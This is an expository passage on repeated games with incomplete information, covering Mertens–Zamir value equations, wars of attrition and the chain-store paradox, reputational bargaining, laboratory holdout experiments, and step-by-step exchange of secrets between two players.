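In Mertens and Zamir's example, f depends only on the two doubts, D and E. When Bob is still very unsure of Ann, D is large, and Ann gains by revealing until D falls to a level at which silence is worth exactly f. If g(E) is the long-run value in this region, that level is D = E − g(E), because silence there gives her a payoff of E − D.

With D held at that level, f must run straight, as a function of q, up to the point where E is 1/2 and silence is worth D − 1/2. This line must also be tangent to the curve g, since a kink would make f either convex in p or concave in q at that point. These conditions give

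g′(E)(1/2 − E) = E − 1/2 − 2g(E), with g(0) = 0,

and the solution is g(E) = −E(1 − 2E). It reaches its lowest point, −1/8, when E is 1/4 and D is 3/8. Beyond that point f stays flat, so the complete solution is:

- −E(1 − 2E) if E is at most 1/4 and D is at least 2E(1 − E);
- −1/8 if E is at least 1/4 and D is at least 3/8;
- −E + 2a(2E − a) otherwise, where a = (1 − √(1 − 2D))/2.

At even odds the limit is therefore −1/8, halfway between what the two players can guarantee. The equations hold there. With p = 1/2, the larger of u and f falls from 0 to −1/8 as E rises to 1/4, stays there until E is 3/8, then climbs back to 0. Taking vex removes the final climb and leaves −1/8. With q = 1/2, the smaller of u and f rises from −1/2 to −1/8 as D increases to 3/8 and is flat from then on. This function is already concave, so cav changes nothing.

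The table shows who gains by revealing at several pairs of doubts.

| Bob's doubt D | Ann's doubt E | Value of silence, u | Long-run value, f | Who gains by revealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | −1/8 | Bob |
| 1/2 | 1/4 | −1/4 | −1/8 | Ann |
| 3/8 | 1/4 | −1/8 | −1/8 | Neither |
| 1/2 | 0 | −1/2 | 0 | Ann |
| 0 | 1/2 | −1/2 | −1/2 | Neither |

At even odds Ann would do well to stay silent, so Bob reveals enough of his secret to move her belief to 1/4 or 3/4. She would now lose 1/4 per round by staying silent, so she reveals enough of hers to move his belief to 3/8 or 5/8. Both can then stay silent while she loses 1/8 per round. If Bob revealed everything at the start, Ann would do the same and lose nothing, so he does better to reveal only part of his secret, and she reveals less of hers in response.

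### How fast the values converge

In a game of T rounds, the value differs from its limit by at most order 1/√T, the same bound as when only one player has a secret. If the players see only signals about each other's moves, the bound is of order 1/T^(1/3), provided the signals do not depend on the states. With signals, cutting the bound by a factor of ten takes 1,000 times as many rounds instead of 100. Renault reports that neither rate can be improved in general, whether one side has a secret or both do.

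An example with one informed player, Ann, shows that the gap can be this large. In state A, Bob pays 3 or −1, depending on his column, if Ann plays Top, and −3 or 1 if she plays Bottom. In state B, he pays 2 or −2 for Top and −2 or 2 for Bottom. Ann's long-run average gain from knowing the state is 0, because the non-revealing value is 0 whatever Bob believes about the state.

Over T rounds, however, the value per round is close to c/√T, where c is the height of the standard bell curve at the point with a share p of its area to the left. At even odds c is about 0.4, so Ann earns about 0.04 per round over 100 rounds and about 0.004 per round over 10,000, although her total winnings grow from about 4 to about 40.

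### When the secrets are related

If the types are correlated, two separate beliefs p and q are not enough, and the players have to keep track of the joint probabilities of all pairs of types. In the first section's example, the two claimants' strengths tended to match. When the first one claims, an outsider who sees only that claim raises the probability that she is strong from 1/4 to 5/11, and the probability that her rival is strong from 1/4 to 7/22, although the rival has done nothing.

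But her claim cannot change her own belief about her rival, whether she is strong or weak, because she learns nothing about him from her own move. A player can only multiply the joint probabilities by factors that depend on her own type. Mertens and Zamir therefore defined concavity for Ann along the joint distributions she can reach this way, and convexity for Bob along those he can reach. With these definitions, the guarantees and the pair of equations keep the same form.

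Mertens and Zamir (1980), in *Minmax and maxmin of repeated games with incomplete information*, extended the results about guarantees to a larger family of games. *Some Results on Zero-Sum Games with Incomplete Information* shows that many other results for independent types have counterparts for correlated ones. According to *Differential games with asymmetric and correlated information* (2014), Miquel Oliu-Barton proved that, even with correlated types, the values converge to the same limit as when all rounds have equal weight, provided the largest weight on a single round tends to 0.

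The players can know the value of a game without knowing how to play it. A recursive formula like the one for Ann's hiding game gives the value of each finite game, but it depends on both players' beliefs, and Ann cannot compute q without knowing Bob's strategy. Bernard De Meyer found a way around this for games with one informed player by studying a "dual" game, in which Ann chooses the state herself but pays a fee that depends on her choice. Bob can solve the dual game using only a list of fees, one for each state. After each round, he adjusts each fee by what Ann's move would have earned her in that state, so he never needs to work out what her moves reveal about the state.

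De Meyer and Alexandre Marino extended the method to games where both sides have independent secrets, and *Optimal strategies in repeated games with incomplete information* (2014) studies the case where the secrets are correlated.

### Knowing the payments but not the opponent's beliefs

The previous section assumed that Ann knew both the payments and how likely Bob thought each state was. The second assumption is essential. Sorin and Zamir (1985), in *A 2-Person Game with Lack of Information on 1½ Sides*, studied a game in which Ann knows the payment table but is unsure what Bob believes about it.

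In one example, Bob is equally likely to learn that the table is A or to learn only that A and B are equally likely, so the overall probability of A is 3/4. Ann learns the actual table but not what Bob has learned. If neither player uses private information, Ann can win something only when the overall probability of A is between 3/8 and 5/8. So she has to make B look more likely than it did at first.

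Suppose Ann's moves bring the overall probability of A down to 5/8. A Bob who began with even odds now gives A a probability of 5/14, which is below 3/8, and he has a column with which he loses nothing at that belief. A Bob who knows that the table is A has another column with which he loses nothing. Pushing the overall probability lower makes the first Bob more confident that the table is B. Ann therefore cannot guarantee more than 0.

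Bob can guarantee only that he loses no more than he would if Ann also knew which information he had. That amount is positive, because Ann would then hide her knowledge whenever Bob had even odds. The maxmin and minmax differ, so the endless game has no value, even though one player knows everything about the payments. The values of the finite games still converge, since this is a game with correlated types. Sorin and Zamir show that for some starting probabilities the limit lies strictly between the maxmin and the minmax.

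Sorin and Zamir conclude that the results for one informed player apply only when that player also knows what her opponent believes. They argue that types are typically correlated, because a player's type normally includes her beliefs about the other player. For example, a firm that has investigated its rival's costs has beliefs that depend on those costs.

### Secrets that change on both sides

Ann's advantage in the hiding game grew when the state could switch between rounds. Gensbittel and Renault studied games in which both players have a secret state that can change this way. The two states follow independent Markov chains, meaning that each changes at random with fixed probabilities that depend only on its current value. Gensbittel and Renault proved that the values of the finite games always converge as the number of rounds grows.

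The limit depends on how much of each secret lasts. In one of Gensbittel and Renault's examples, a player's state can be a, b or c. States a and b switch with probability 1/3 in each round, and c never changes. Whether the state is c is a permanent secret, which a player can use up by revealing it. Whether it is currently a or b is a temporary secret, because the opponent's knowledge of it soon goes out of date. They therefore call a strategy non-revealing if the opponent learns nothing from it about the permanent part, even if the player uses the temporary part. The limit satisfies Mertens and Zamir's equations with u replaced by the long-run value of the game in which both players use only such strategies.

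The endless game has a value again if both secrets are entirely temporary, meaning that each state can eventually lead to every other and the changes do not follow a fixed cycle. Ann can ignore her secret until Bob's belief about it has drifted back close to its long-run average. She then plays an optimal strategy for a long finite game, forgets what has happened and starts again. Bob can do the same, so both can secure nearly the same average payoff, which does not depend on the initial beliefs. Neither player ever finishes revealing information, so the other gains nothing by waiting for that to happen.

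In the extreme case, chance redraws both states in every round. The four-matrix game then becomes a series of unrelated single rounds, and Ann loses 1/2 in each, four times her long-run loss with permanent secrets. Bob can use his secret fully every time because revealing it doesn't hurt him in later rounds. But a state that always alternates between a and b is effectively a permanent secret, because anyone who learns it once knows it in every later round.

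The value of a game with changing secrets is usually hard to compute, and Gensbittel and Renault give no general method for finding it from the payments and the switching probabilities. *Zero-sum repeated games* (2013) gives examples from broader classes of games in which the values of the finite games have no limit as the games get longer.

### Stopping games with secrets on both sides

In the stopping game with foresight described earlier, only one player had advance knowledge. *Martingale Theory for Dynkin Games with Asymmetric Information* (De Angelis, Palczewski and Smith, 2025) develops a theory of zero-sum stopping games that covers essentially any division of information between the two players. Earlier work by De Angelis, Palczewski and Nikita Merkulov had shown that, under mild technical conditions, such games have a value and both players have optimal strategies if the players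 can randomise when they stop. The difficulty with the endless repeated game does not arise here. In that game the payment is an average over unlimited rounds, so players lose nothing by waiting, whereas in a stopping game the payment depends on who stops and when.

The 2025 paper gives necessary conditions and sufficient conditions for a pair of stopping rules to be optimal. When both players have the same information, they share one estimate of what the game is worth, and each stops when that estimate equals the payment for stopping. With private information, each player has a separate estimate, based on what they know and what they infer from the other player not having stopped yet. The two estimates can differ throughout the game and agree only on average, when calculated before either player receives private information. Each player is willing to stop only when their expected payment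 from stopping equals their own estimate.

De Angelis and colleagues work out two classes of games, and in both one player knows everything. For secrets on both sides, they point to a result by Fabien Gensbittel and Christine Grün. In that game, each player watches a private state that changes at random, and the payment depends on both states. Neither player sees the other's state, so each can learn about it only from the fact that the other has not yet stopped the game. Gensbittel and Grün proved that both players still have optimal strategies.

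## What happens when each side can pretend to be tougher than it is?

In the contests of the last two sections, one player's loss was always the other's gain. In a price war or a strike, both sides lose something every week until one gives in and the other takes the prize. Game theorists call this a war of attrition. A player may hold out because she doesn't mind the losses, or because she wants to seem not to mind them. Her reputation is the probability others assign to her being a type that never gives in.

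### The chain-store paradox

In 1978 Reinhard Selten described a chain with a shop in each of 20 towns. In each town, one local firm could open a rival shop. The local firms decide one after another, and each sees what happened in the earlier towns. When a firm enters, the chain either shares the market or starts a price war. Kreps and Wilson analysed this game, with the chain as "the monopolist", in *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982). These payoffs fit their version:

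| In each town | Monopolist | Entrant |
|---|---|---|
| Entrant stays out | 2 | 0 |
| Entrant enters, monopolist shares | 0 | 1/2 |
| Entrant enters, monopolist fights | −1 | −1/2 |

If every firm reasons backward from the last town, all 20 firms enter and the monopolist earns nothing. In the last town, the monopolist has no later entrants to deter, so it shares the market, and the last firm, knowing this, enters. What the monopolist does in the nineteenth town cannot change that, so it shares there too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier town. As Milgrom and Roberts (1982) point out in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, the argument applies even after an unbroken run of price wars, because the next entrant would still expect the monopolist to share. Yet five price wars would cost the monopolist only 5, and if they kept the other fifteen firms out, it would earn 30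 in those towns. Selten thought deterrence the more plausible outcome and called its conflict with the backward argument a paradox.

### A small doubt is enough

Kreps and Wilson answered this by letting the entrants doubt the monopolist's payoffs. The entrants think the monopolist may be strong, meaning it would rather fight an entrant (payoff 0) than share the market (payoff −1). Otherwise it is weak and has the payoffs in the table. A strong monopolist always fights, so a monopolist that shares even once shows that it is weak, and every later firm enters.

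We find the equilibrium by working backwards. In the last town, a weak monopolist shares the market and only a strong one fights, so the entrant stays out if it thinks the monopolist is strong with probability above 1/2.

In the second-to-last town, let p be the probability that the monopolist is strong, with p below 1/2. A weak monopolist cannot always fight here, because the last entrant would then learn nothing from a fight and would enter anyway. It cannot always share either, because the last entrant would then take a fight as proof of strength and stay out, so a weak monopolist could give up 1 by fighting and gain 2 in the last town. It therefore fights just often enough that a fight raises the last entrant's belief that it is strong to exactly 1/2. That entrant is then indifferent between entering and staying out, and it stays out half the time, which makes the fight worth −1 + (1/2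 × 2) = 0, the same as sharing.

By the splitting formula, a fight can raise the belief from p to 1/2 only if it happens with probability p/(1/2) = 2p. The firm in the second-to-last town therefore expects a fight with probability 2p and stays out if 2p is above 1/2, that is, if p is above 1/4. By the same reasoning, the threshold halves with each earlier town, so a firm with n towns left, including its own, stays out if p is above (1/2)ⁿ.

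Suppose the monopolist is strong with probability 0.1. Since 0.1 lies between 1/16 and 1/8, firms stay out as long as at least four towns remain. The first 17 of the 20 firms therefore never enter, and a weak monopolist earns 34. In the third town from the end, the firm enters, and a weak monopolist fights with probability 1/3. If firms put the probability that the monopolist is strong at only 0.001, they still stay out until nine towns remain, and a weak monopolist earns 22.

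No price war happens in the first 17 towns because the firms know that the weak monopolist would fight any entrant, since sharing would cost it all its later profits. Milgrom and Roberts prove something similar in a model where the monopolist always prefers to share, but entrants suspect it may follow a fixed rule of either fighting every entrant or sharing with every entrant. As that suspicion shrinks to zero, the probability that fighting would deter entry stays well above zero, while the probability that a fight occurs goes to zero. An industry may therefore have no price wars because potential entrants expect one if they enter.

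Selten's argument requires the monopolist's payoffs to be common knowledge, so it can fail even when every entrant knows that the monopolist is weak. If entrants aren't sure that the others know it, the monopolist may still fight early on to look tough to any who might not know, and each entrant has reason to fear a fight.

Odd beliefs can support other equilibria, as they did in signalling games. With two towns left and a 2/3 chance that the monopolist is strong, there is an equilibrium in which the first firm enters and even a strong monopolist shares, because the second firm would take a fight as a sign of weakness. Kreps and Wilson exclude this by requiring that fighting never makes the monopolist look weaker. Except at a few exact values of the prior, play must then be the same as in the equilibrium above.

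### When the entrant may be strong too

In their second model, one entrant can enter repeatedly, and it may also be strong. A strong entrant profits from entering even if the monopolist fights. A weak entrant now has a reason to keep entering, and a weak monopolist to keep fighting, since each hopes the other will give in first. Milgrom and Roberts compare this model to the price war between Folger's and Maxwell House that broke out when Procter & Gamble brought Folger's coffee to the eastern United States.

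Kreps and Wilson make the rounds so short that time runs continuously. Here the contest lasts 100 months, and the payoffs in the table are now per month. Strong players never give in. If the entrant ever stays out, it reveals that it is weak, so by the one-sided result it stays out to the end and the monopolist earns 2 a month. If the monopolist ever shares, the entrant stays in to the end and earns 1/2 a month. With t months left, winning is therefore worth 2t to a weak monopolist and t/2 to a weak entrant. While they fight, the monopolist loses 1 a month and the entrant loses 1/2.

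A weak player cannot plan to give in for certain on a particular date. Anyone who held out past that date would look certain to be strong, the other side would give in, and so holding out slightly longer would pay. Weak players therefore give in at random times, which they will do only if they are indifferent between giving in and carrying on. Each side's indifference determines how fast the other side gives in:

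- Another month of fighting costs a weak monopolist 1, and it wins 2t if the entrant gives in. It is indifferent if the entrant gives in with probability 1/(2t) per month.
- Another month costs a weak entrant 1/2, and it wins t/2 if the monopolist gives in. It is indifferent if the monopolist gives in with probability 1/t per month.

With 50 months left, the monopolist has a 2% chance of giving in each month and the entrant a 1% chance, as judged by an opponent who doesn't know the player's type. Each player's rate depends on the opponent's payoffs, not its own. The monopolist gives in faster because the entrant has less to win relative to what it loses by fighting, and would stop fighting if the monopolist were no more likely to give in than the entrant.

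Every month without a surrender makes both sides look stronger. If the monopolist had a 2% probability of giving in this month and didn't, Bayes' rule divides the probability that it is strong by 0.98. Let p be the probability that the monopolist is strong, q the probability that the entrant is, and t the time remaining. Then p grows at the rate 1/t and q at the rate 1/(2t), so p is proportional to 1/t and q to 1/√t, which keeps q proportional to the square root of p.

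The two beliefs must also reach 1 at the same moment, since a weak player who became certain that the other was strong would give in at once. The beliefs therefore climb the curve

q = √p.

In general, if the monopolist earns a when the entrant stays out, and the entrant earns b when the monopolist shares and b − 1 when it fights, the curve is q = p^c, with c = b/(a(1 − b)).

The initial beliefs need not lie on this curve. Suppose the monopolist is strong with probability 0.09 and the entrant with probability 0.1. On the curve, the entrant's probability would be 0.3, the square root of 0.09, so at 0.1 the entrant looks too weak to fight on equal terms. A weak entrant therefore usually stays out from the start. Strong entrants always enter, so if the total probability of entry is 1/3, entry raises the belief that the entrant is strong from 0.1 to 0.1/(1/3) = 0.3. This requires weak entrants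 to enter with probability 7/27, or about 26%.

The fight then follows the curve:

| Months left | Monopolist strong (p) | Entrant strong (q) | Fight still going, if it began |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 100% |
| 36 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 22% |
| 25 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 12.5% |
| 16 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 6.4% |
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 2.7% |

Half of all fights end within 37 months. With nine months left (9% of the total), every weak player has given in, so only pairs of strong players are still fighting.

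A weak entrant expects 0, because it is indifferent between entering and staying out. A weak monopolist also expects 0 once a fight begins, because it is willing to give in at any moment. But with probability 2/3 the entrant never enters and the monopolist earns 2 a month for 100 months, so the monopolist's expected payoff before the entrant decides is about 133. For a contest lasting T months, it is 4T/3.

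Kreps and Wilson sketched the continuous version. They were "quite sure" it is the limit of the game with many short rounds, but had not checked all the details.

### What a rival's reputation costs

In the one-sided model, the monopolist's reputation earned it nearly the whole prize, and for most of the game it didn't have to fight. In the table, the monopolist's reputation stays at 0.09 while the entrant's varies, again over 100 months.

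| Probability that the entrant is strong | Weak monopolist expects | Weak entrant expects |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 133 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 32 |

When the entrant is certainly weak, the monopolist gets everything. When the entrant's reputation reaches 0.3, both weak players have an expected payoff of zero because the price war wipes out what they could have had, which was 200 between them if the entrant had stayed out or 50 if the monopolist had shared. At 0.5, the monopolist is the one that looks too weak, and it gives in at once 64% of the time, which is worth 0.64 × 50 = 32 to the entrant.

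Only the side that looks weaker gives in at the start, and only the other side gains from its reputation. Which side looks weaker depends on the payoffs as well as the probabilities. The monopolist needs a reputation of only 0.09 to match an entrant with a reputation of 0.3, because it has more to win relative to its costs. Only the firms bear these losses. Their customers pay less during a price war, so a regulator might view the war differently.

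A long fight requires both sides to benefit later from looking strong. Kreps and Wilson also considered a monopolist that meets a succession of entrants who are all of the same type and each play only once. If the first entrant is weak, it nearly always stays out, because only the other entrants would benefit from its reputation. A weak monopolist still fights the first few entrants with substantial probability, to deter weak ones from entering.

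### Stubborn bargainers

A bargainer can also pretend that she will never accept less than some share. The buyers and sellers considered earlier had secret values and costs. In *Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000), everyone knows what the deal is worth, and the only secret is whether a player is stubborn. An ordinary player can imitate a stubborn one, who always demands the same share and accepts nothing less.

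Suppose two people are dividing a sum of 1. Player 1 demands α₁ and player 2 demands α₂, and the demands add up to more than 1. Each discounts the future, at rates r₁ and r₂. If player 2 gives in, she gets 1 − α₁. Waiting costs her r₂(1 − α₁) per unit of time. If player 1 gives in first, she gets α₂ instead, a gain of α₁ + α₂ − 1. She is indifferent if player 1 gives in at the rate

λ₁ = r₂(1 − α₁)/(α₁ + α₂ − 1),

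and the formula for λ₂ is the same with the players exchanged. Player 1's reputation starts at z₁, the prior probability that he is stubborn. After time t it is z₁/(1 − F₁(t)), as *Reputational Bargaining* puts it, where F₁(t) is the probability that he has given in by then. At a constant rate, reputation therefore grows exponentially.

Suppose both sides demand 0.6 of a deal, and each is stubborn with probability 0.01. Each month of delay loses player 1 10% of the deal's value and player 2 20%. Player 1 gives in at a rate of 0.4 a month and player 2 at 0.2. Starting from 0.01, player 1's reputation for stubbornness would reach 1 in 11.5 months, and player 2's would take 23. Both must reach 1 at the same time, so player 2's reputation has to jump to 0.1 at the start. This happens if she gives in immediately with probability 1 − 0.01/0.1 = 0.9 and is then seen not to have done so. Player 1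 expects 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58, and player 2 expects 0.4.

The player who gives in faster does better. Player 1 has to give in quickly to keep an impatient opponent waiting, so his continued resistance is stronger evidence that he is stubborn. Player 2 cannot build a reputation for stubbornness as quickly.

If the two players are equally impatient, equally likely to be stubborn and both demand 0.6, neither gives in at the start. Each expects 0.4, and delay destroys the remaining 0.2, however rare stubborn people are. Either player can do better by demanding slightly less, and the advantage grows as stubborn people become rarer. Suppose player 1 demands 0.55 while player 2 still demands 0.6. He then gives in at a rate of 3r and she at 2.67r, where r is their common discount rate. If each is stubborn with probability 0.01, player 2 gives in at once 40% of the time and player 1 expects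 0.46. If that probability is one in a million, she gives in at once 78% of the time and he expects 0.52.

This competition determines the division. With discount rates of 10% and 20%, suppose player 1 demands 2/3. If player 2 demands more than 1/3, then r₁(1 − α₂) is below 1/15, while r₂(1 − α₁) equals 1/15. Player 1's reputation therefore grows faster, and when stubbornness is very rare, player 2 almost always gives in at once. Player 2 can secure 1/3 in the same way. Abreu and Gul prove more generally that if there are enough kinds of stubborn type on both sides, then as those types become rare, delay disappears and the players' shares become inversely proportional to their discount rates.

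The outcome does not depend on who makes offers or when, provided both players can make them frequently. This is a considerable advantage because earlier theories of bargaining with private information depended heavily on who made the offers and how much time passed between them, as Levin (2006) points out in lecture notes on the same model, also called *Bargaining and Reputation*.

### Two patient players

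Kreps and Wilson's contest has a deadline, and Abreu and Gul's ends with an agreement. Atakan and Ekmekci (2008), in *Reputation with Long Run Players*, study an endless game between two equally patient players, either of whom may be stubborn. In their game, a stubborn player follows the strategy an ordinary player would publicly commit to if she could.

Suppose the opera lover and the football fan from the cheap-talk game face the same choice repeatedly. In each round, a player now gets 2 if they both go to that player's favourite event, 1 if they both go to the other, and 0 if they separate. A stubborn player goes to her favourite every time. If she may be stubborn but her partner is known not to be, then as both become very patient, she gets close to 2 a round in every equilibrium. Her partner would have to resist for a long time to find out that she is ordinary, and he would get 0 in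 each of those rounds instead of the 1 he would get by giving in.

If either may be stubborn, play comes to resemble a war of attrition as the rounds become shorter and more frequent. Both go to their own favourites and get 0 until one of them gives in. From then on, the one who gave in gets 1 a round and the other gets 2. The general formula for the rate at which player i gives in is

λᵢ = r lⱼ / g,

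where r is the common discount rate, lⱼ is what the other player loses per unit of time by insisting, and g is the gain from winning, both measured against the payoff from giving in. For the couple, lⱼ and g are both 1, so each gives in at the rate r. If they discount by 1% a round, each gives in with a probability of about 1% a round.

Suppose each player is stubborn with probability 0.1. The fight can last 230 rounds, and each expects an average of 1 a round, the same as from giving in immediately. Together they get 2 a round, when they could have had 3. If one is stubborn with probability 0.1 and the other with probability 0.01, the player less likely to be stubborn gives in at the start 90% of the time and expects 1, while the other expects 1.9. More generally, a player does better if she is more likely to be stubborn or if her opponent loses more by resisting. Even the favoured player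 gets less than she would if she were the only one with a reputation.

The one-sided result was itself hard to establish for players who are equally patient. Martin Cripps and Jonathan Thomas had shown that it can fail when both players choose at the same time, even in a game where they want the same thing. Suppose that both get 1 if player 1 plays Up and player 2 plays Left, and little or nothing otherwise. Player 1 may be a type that always plays Up. Even so, in some equilibria player 2 keeps playing Right for a very long time. She fears that if she tried Left, player 1 might play Down, and that both would then get low payoffs from that point on. Player 1 is willing to play Down now and then because he expects her to play Right, and against Right he gets the same payoff from Up and Down.

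In Atakan and Ekmekci's model, player 1 sees player 2's move before he replies. If she plays Left, Up gives him 1 immediately and strengthens his reputation, while Down would lose him both. He therefore won't punish her for playing Left. Their two-sided theorem uses the same step. A player who gives in can expect the loser's payoff from then on only because the one-sided result determines how play continues. If play could continue in many ways, the war could also take many forms.

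### Holding out in the laboratory

*The Holdout Game* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) reports an experiment in which pairs of subjects repeatedly chose whether to give in or hold out. Both received a fixed benefit in every round in which at least one of them gave in, but giving in had a cost, and each knew only her own. Suppose the benefit is 10 and the cost is either 5 or 15. A high-cost player should always hold out, because giving in would lose her 5. A low-cost player would rather give in and keep 5 than have nobody give in, but she would most like the other player to give in instead. Two low-cost players therefore each want to seem high-cost.

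After each round, each subject saw what the other had done, and the game had no fixed end. McKelvey and Palfrey compared the subjects' behaviour with equilibria in which both players follow the same rule that depends only on their current beliefs, like the climb along Kreps and Wilson's curve. The subjects did not play this way, although experienced subjects came closer.

The evidence on where play ended up was more favourable. McKelvey and Palfrey could not reject the hypothesis that pairs moved towards an equilibrium that fitted their true costs, even though players did not always discover each other's costs. This can happen because a low-cost player who always holds out against a partner who always gives in has no reason to change, and neither does the partner, who may never find out that the low-cost player was bluffing. But failing to reject a hypothesis is weak support for it, and a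 pair can settle into this pattern without calculating any probabilities.

Embrey, Frechette and Lehrer (2015) tested Abreu and Gul's theory in *Bargaining and Reputation: An Experiment on Bargaining in the Presence of Behavioural Types*. They introduced bargainers who stuck to fixed demands, whom subjects could imitate. Subjects did imitate them, which is the theory's central prediction. But they made aggressive demands more often, and their conflicts lasted longer, than the theory predicts. Real bargainers may therefore lose more by trying to look tough than the theory predicts.

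The two experiments test different parts of the argument. In the holdout game, some players' costs gave them a real reason never to give in, so the experimenters did not have to add irrational players. In the bargaining game, the experimenters added the stubborn players. Adding them makes the prediction more precise, but it does not show that people outside the laboratory suspect one another of the kind of stubbornness the theory requires.

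### Which odd types?

Kreps and Wilson raised the most serious objection to their own approach. They suspected that by choosing the small uncertainty cleverly, "one can get out of a game-theoretic analysis whatever one wishes". They had no theorem to prove this, but if they were right, the results would depend on the players' initial doubts, which game theory has no way of choosing.

In the chain-store game, the outcome depends on which unusual type the entrants think possible. Suppose their doubt is as small as before, but they suspect only that the monopolist might be a type that always shares the market. A fight would then prove that it was an ordinary weak monopolist, which shares in the last town anyway. Fighting would deter nobody, and all 20 firms would enter, as in Selten's original game. When both sides have a reputation, the size of the doubt matters too. Raising the entrant's reputation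 from 0.1 to 0.3 eliminated the weak monopolist's expected profit.

Stranger types can undermine even the one-sided result. Atakan and Ekmekci describe one that acts like the ordinary stubborn type as long as the opponent resists, but punishes her forever once she gives in. An opponent who fears this type has a reason to keep resisting, and while she resists she cannot tell it apart from the stubborn type. Their result still holds if all such types are rare compared with the ordinary stubborn one. It also holds, however common other types are, if each of them keeps revealing that it is not the stubborn type at some minimum rate, whatever has happened so far. For the war of attrition between two patient players, they assume that there are no odd types other than the stubborn ones.

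Abreu and Gul give the best reply to the objection, at least for bargaining. They allow many kinds of stubborn demand on each side, and as stubborn types become rare, the players' patience determines the division. The exact mixture of types stops mattering because the players choose whom to imitate. In a related model, Dilip Abreu and David Pearce let the players sign binding contracts and announce their demands at the start. The outcome there also approaches a single solution, whatever game the players repeat. But these results depend on stubborn types that make fixed demands, and the right types must exist. If no stubborn type asked for about 2/3, the patient bargainer in the example above would have nobody to imitate when asking for it.

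Trockel (1986), in *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited*, objects that introducing doubts about payoffs avoids the paradox instead of solving it, since Selten's story rules them out. Trockel keeps the payoffs certain and changes the order of moves. In each town, the monopolist first decides how it would respond to entry, and the local firm then chooses whether to enter without seeing that decision. Trockel argues that this describes the same situation, because the monopolist's decision matters only if the firm enters. The firm can now believe that the monopolist has already decided to fight, in which case its best choice is to stay out.

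In Trockel's version, the monopolist earns 5 in a town without a rival, 2 if it shares and 0 if it fights. If it fights seven entrants and the next nine firms stay out, it earns 45, more than the 40 it would get by sharing in all 20 towns. So after seven fights, the eighth firm can expect another one without concluding that the monopolist is irrational. The argument is weakest in the last town, where deciding to fight never earns the monopolist more than deciding to share, and earns it less if the firm enters, so the firm has little reason to expect a fight. Trockel concedes that the equilibrium is not very plausible with only a few towns but thinks it becomes more plausible as the number of towns grows.

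Leaving out odd types altogether also requires an assumption, that the payoffs are common knowledge. Kreps and Wilson call this a very strong assumption for any real application. In their example with 1,000 towns, a one-in-a-thousand doubt about the payoffs keeps out 991 of the 1,000 firms, all of which would enter without it.

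## Can two players trade secrets step by step without a contract?

In the contests so far, a player cared what her opponent believed because his beliefs affected how he treated her. Suppose instead that nothing Bob does can help or harm Ann directly, but each knows something the other would like to know. Both would gain from a swap, but neither can force the other to go through with it.

### Two coins

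Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille (2013), in *Strategic information exchange*, reduce this problem to a guessing game. Ann and Bob each have a coin, which is tossed once and lands heads with probability 2/3. Ann sees only Bob's coin, and Bob sees only Ann's. In every round, each guesses how their own coin landed. A correct guess earns 1 and a wrong one 0, but neither player learns whether a guess was right until the game is over. They may not talk, but each sees the other's guesses.

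A player with no help guesses heads every time and earns 2/3 of a point per round on average. Ann can inform Bob only by letting her guesses depend on his coin, so she must sometimes guess tails when heads is more likely. Such a guess lowers her expected score for that round from 2/3 to 1/3. Rosenberg and colleagues compare the players to executives of two firms who are barred from trading on their own firm's secrets and are tempted to pass them to each other.

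In the infinitely repeated games of the earlier sections, only the long-run average payoff mattered, so a few bad guesses would do no harm and trading secrets would be easy. Here the players discount later rounds, so every bad guess reduces someone's payoff.

### Why they cannot swap everything at once

Suppose both players plan to name the other's coin in the first round. If Bob's coin shows tails, the plan requires Ann to guess tails. But Bob's guess in the same round reveals to her all he knows, so he has no information left to reward her with or withhold. She does better to guess heads, and the same is true of Bob when Ann's coin shows tails. Taking turns does not help, because the player who discloses last would already have the information he wanted and so have no reason to reveal what he knows.

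If both know which round is the last, this reasoning rules out any useful exchange. Nobody guesses against their own belief in the last round, so nobody can expect a reward for doing so in the round before, and so on back to the start. Bob can't get around this by bringing Ann's belief in heads down to exactly 1/2, where she would lose nothing by guessing either side and could inform him without loss. His guess against his own belief would have to lower her belief from 2/3 to 1/2, and his ordinary guess would then have to raise it above 2/3. Heads is still a best guess for her in both cases, so she gains nothing. He gains nothing either, because he must be willing to make the ordinary guess, which brings no reward. Each player therefore earns exactly 2/3 per round in every equilibrium.

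This result depends on the details of the game. With fair coins, each player could name the other's coin in the first round without lowering her own expected payoff. Rosenberg and colleagues also give an example with fair coins in which each player has a third option, passing, which always gives a payoff of 2/3. In the first round, both players guess, and each guess matches the other's coin two times in three. Each player then gives one side of her own coin a probability of 2/3, so guessing that side and passing have the same expected payoff. In the second round, she can therefore use her choice between them to reveal the other's coin without losing anything. Each player's expected payoffs over the three rounds are 1/2, 2/3 and 1, a total of 2.17, compared with 2 from always passing. A player who passes in the first round gets no more information, so both prefer to take part.

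### How an open-ended exchange works

With no last round, Ann and Bob can do much better. Suppose each round counts 99% as much as the one before it. The following equilibrium uses Rosenberg and colleagues' construction.

In the first round, Bob guesses heads, and Ann's guess matches Bob's coin 95% of the time, whichever way it landed. Bob's belief that his coin shows heads rises from 0.667 to 0.974 if she guesses heads and falls to 0.095 if she guesses tails. From then on, he can guess right 95% of the time on average.

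In the second round, Ann guesses heads and Bob tells her about her coin in the same way. Ann must be willing to make either guess in the first round, although guessing tails lowers her score by 1/3 of a point. Bob therefore tells her slightly more if she guessed tails. Her later guesses are then right 95% of the time, compared with 94.7% if she guessed heads. This small difference is enough because she benefits from it in every later round.

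Suppose Bob has now guessed against his own belief too, choosing tails when he believed heads with probability 0.974 and so giving up 0.95 of a point. In the third round, Ann compensates him by revealing a little more about his coin. If it is heads, she almost always makes her own best guess, but if it is tails, she guesses against her own belief 39% of the time. When Bob sees her make her best guess, his belief in heads rises from 0.974 to 0.984, and an extra percentage point of accuracy over the rest of the game is worth about one point. When he sees her guess against her belief, his belief in heads drops to 0.026. He is then almost certain of tails and owes Ann compensation, which he gives in the same way in the next round.

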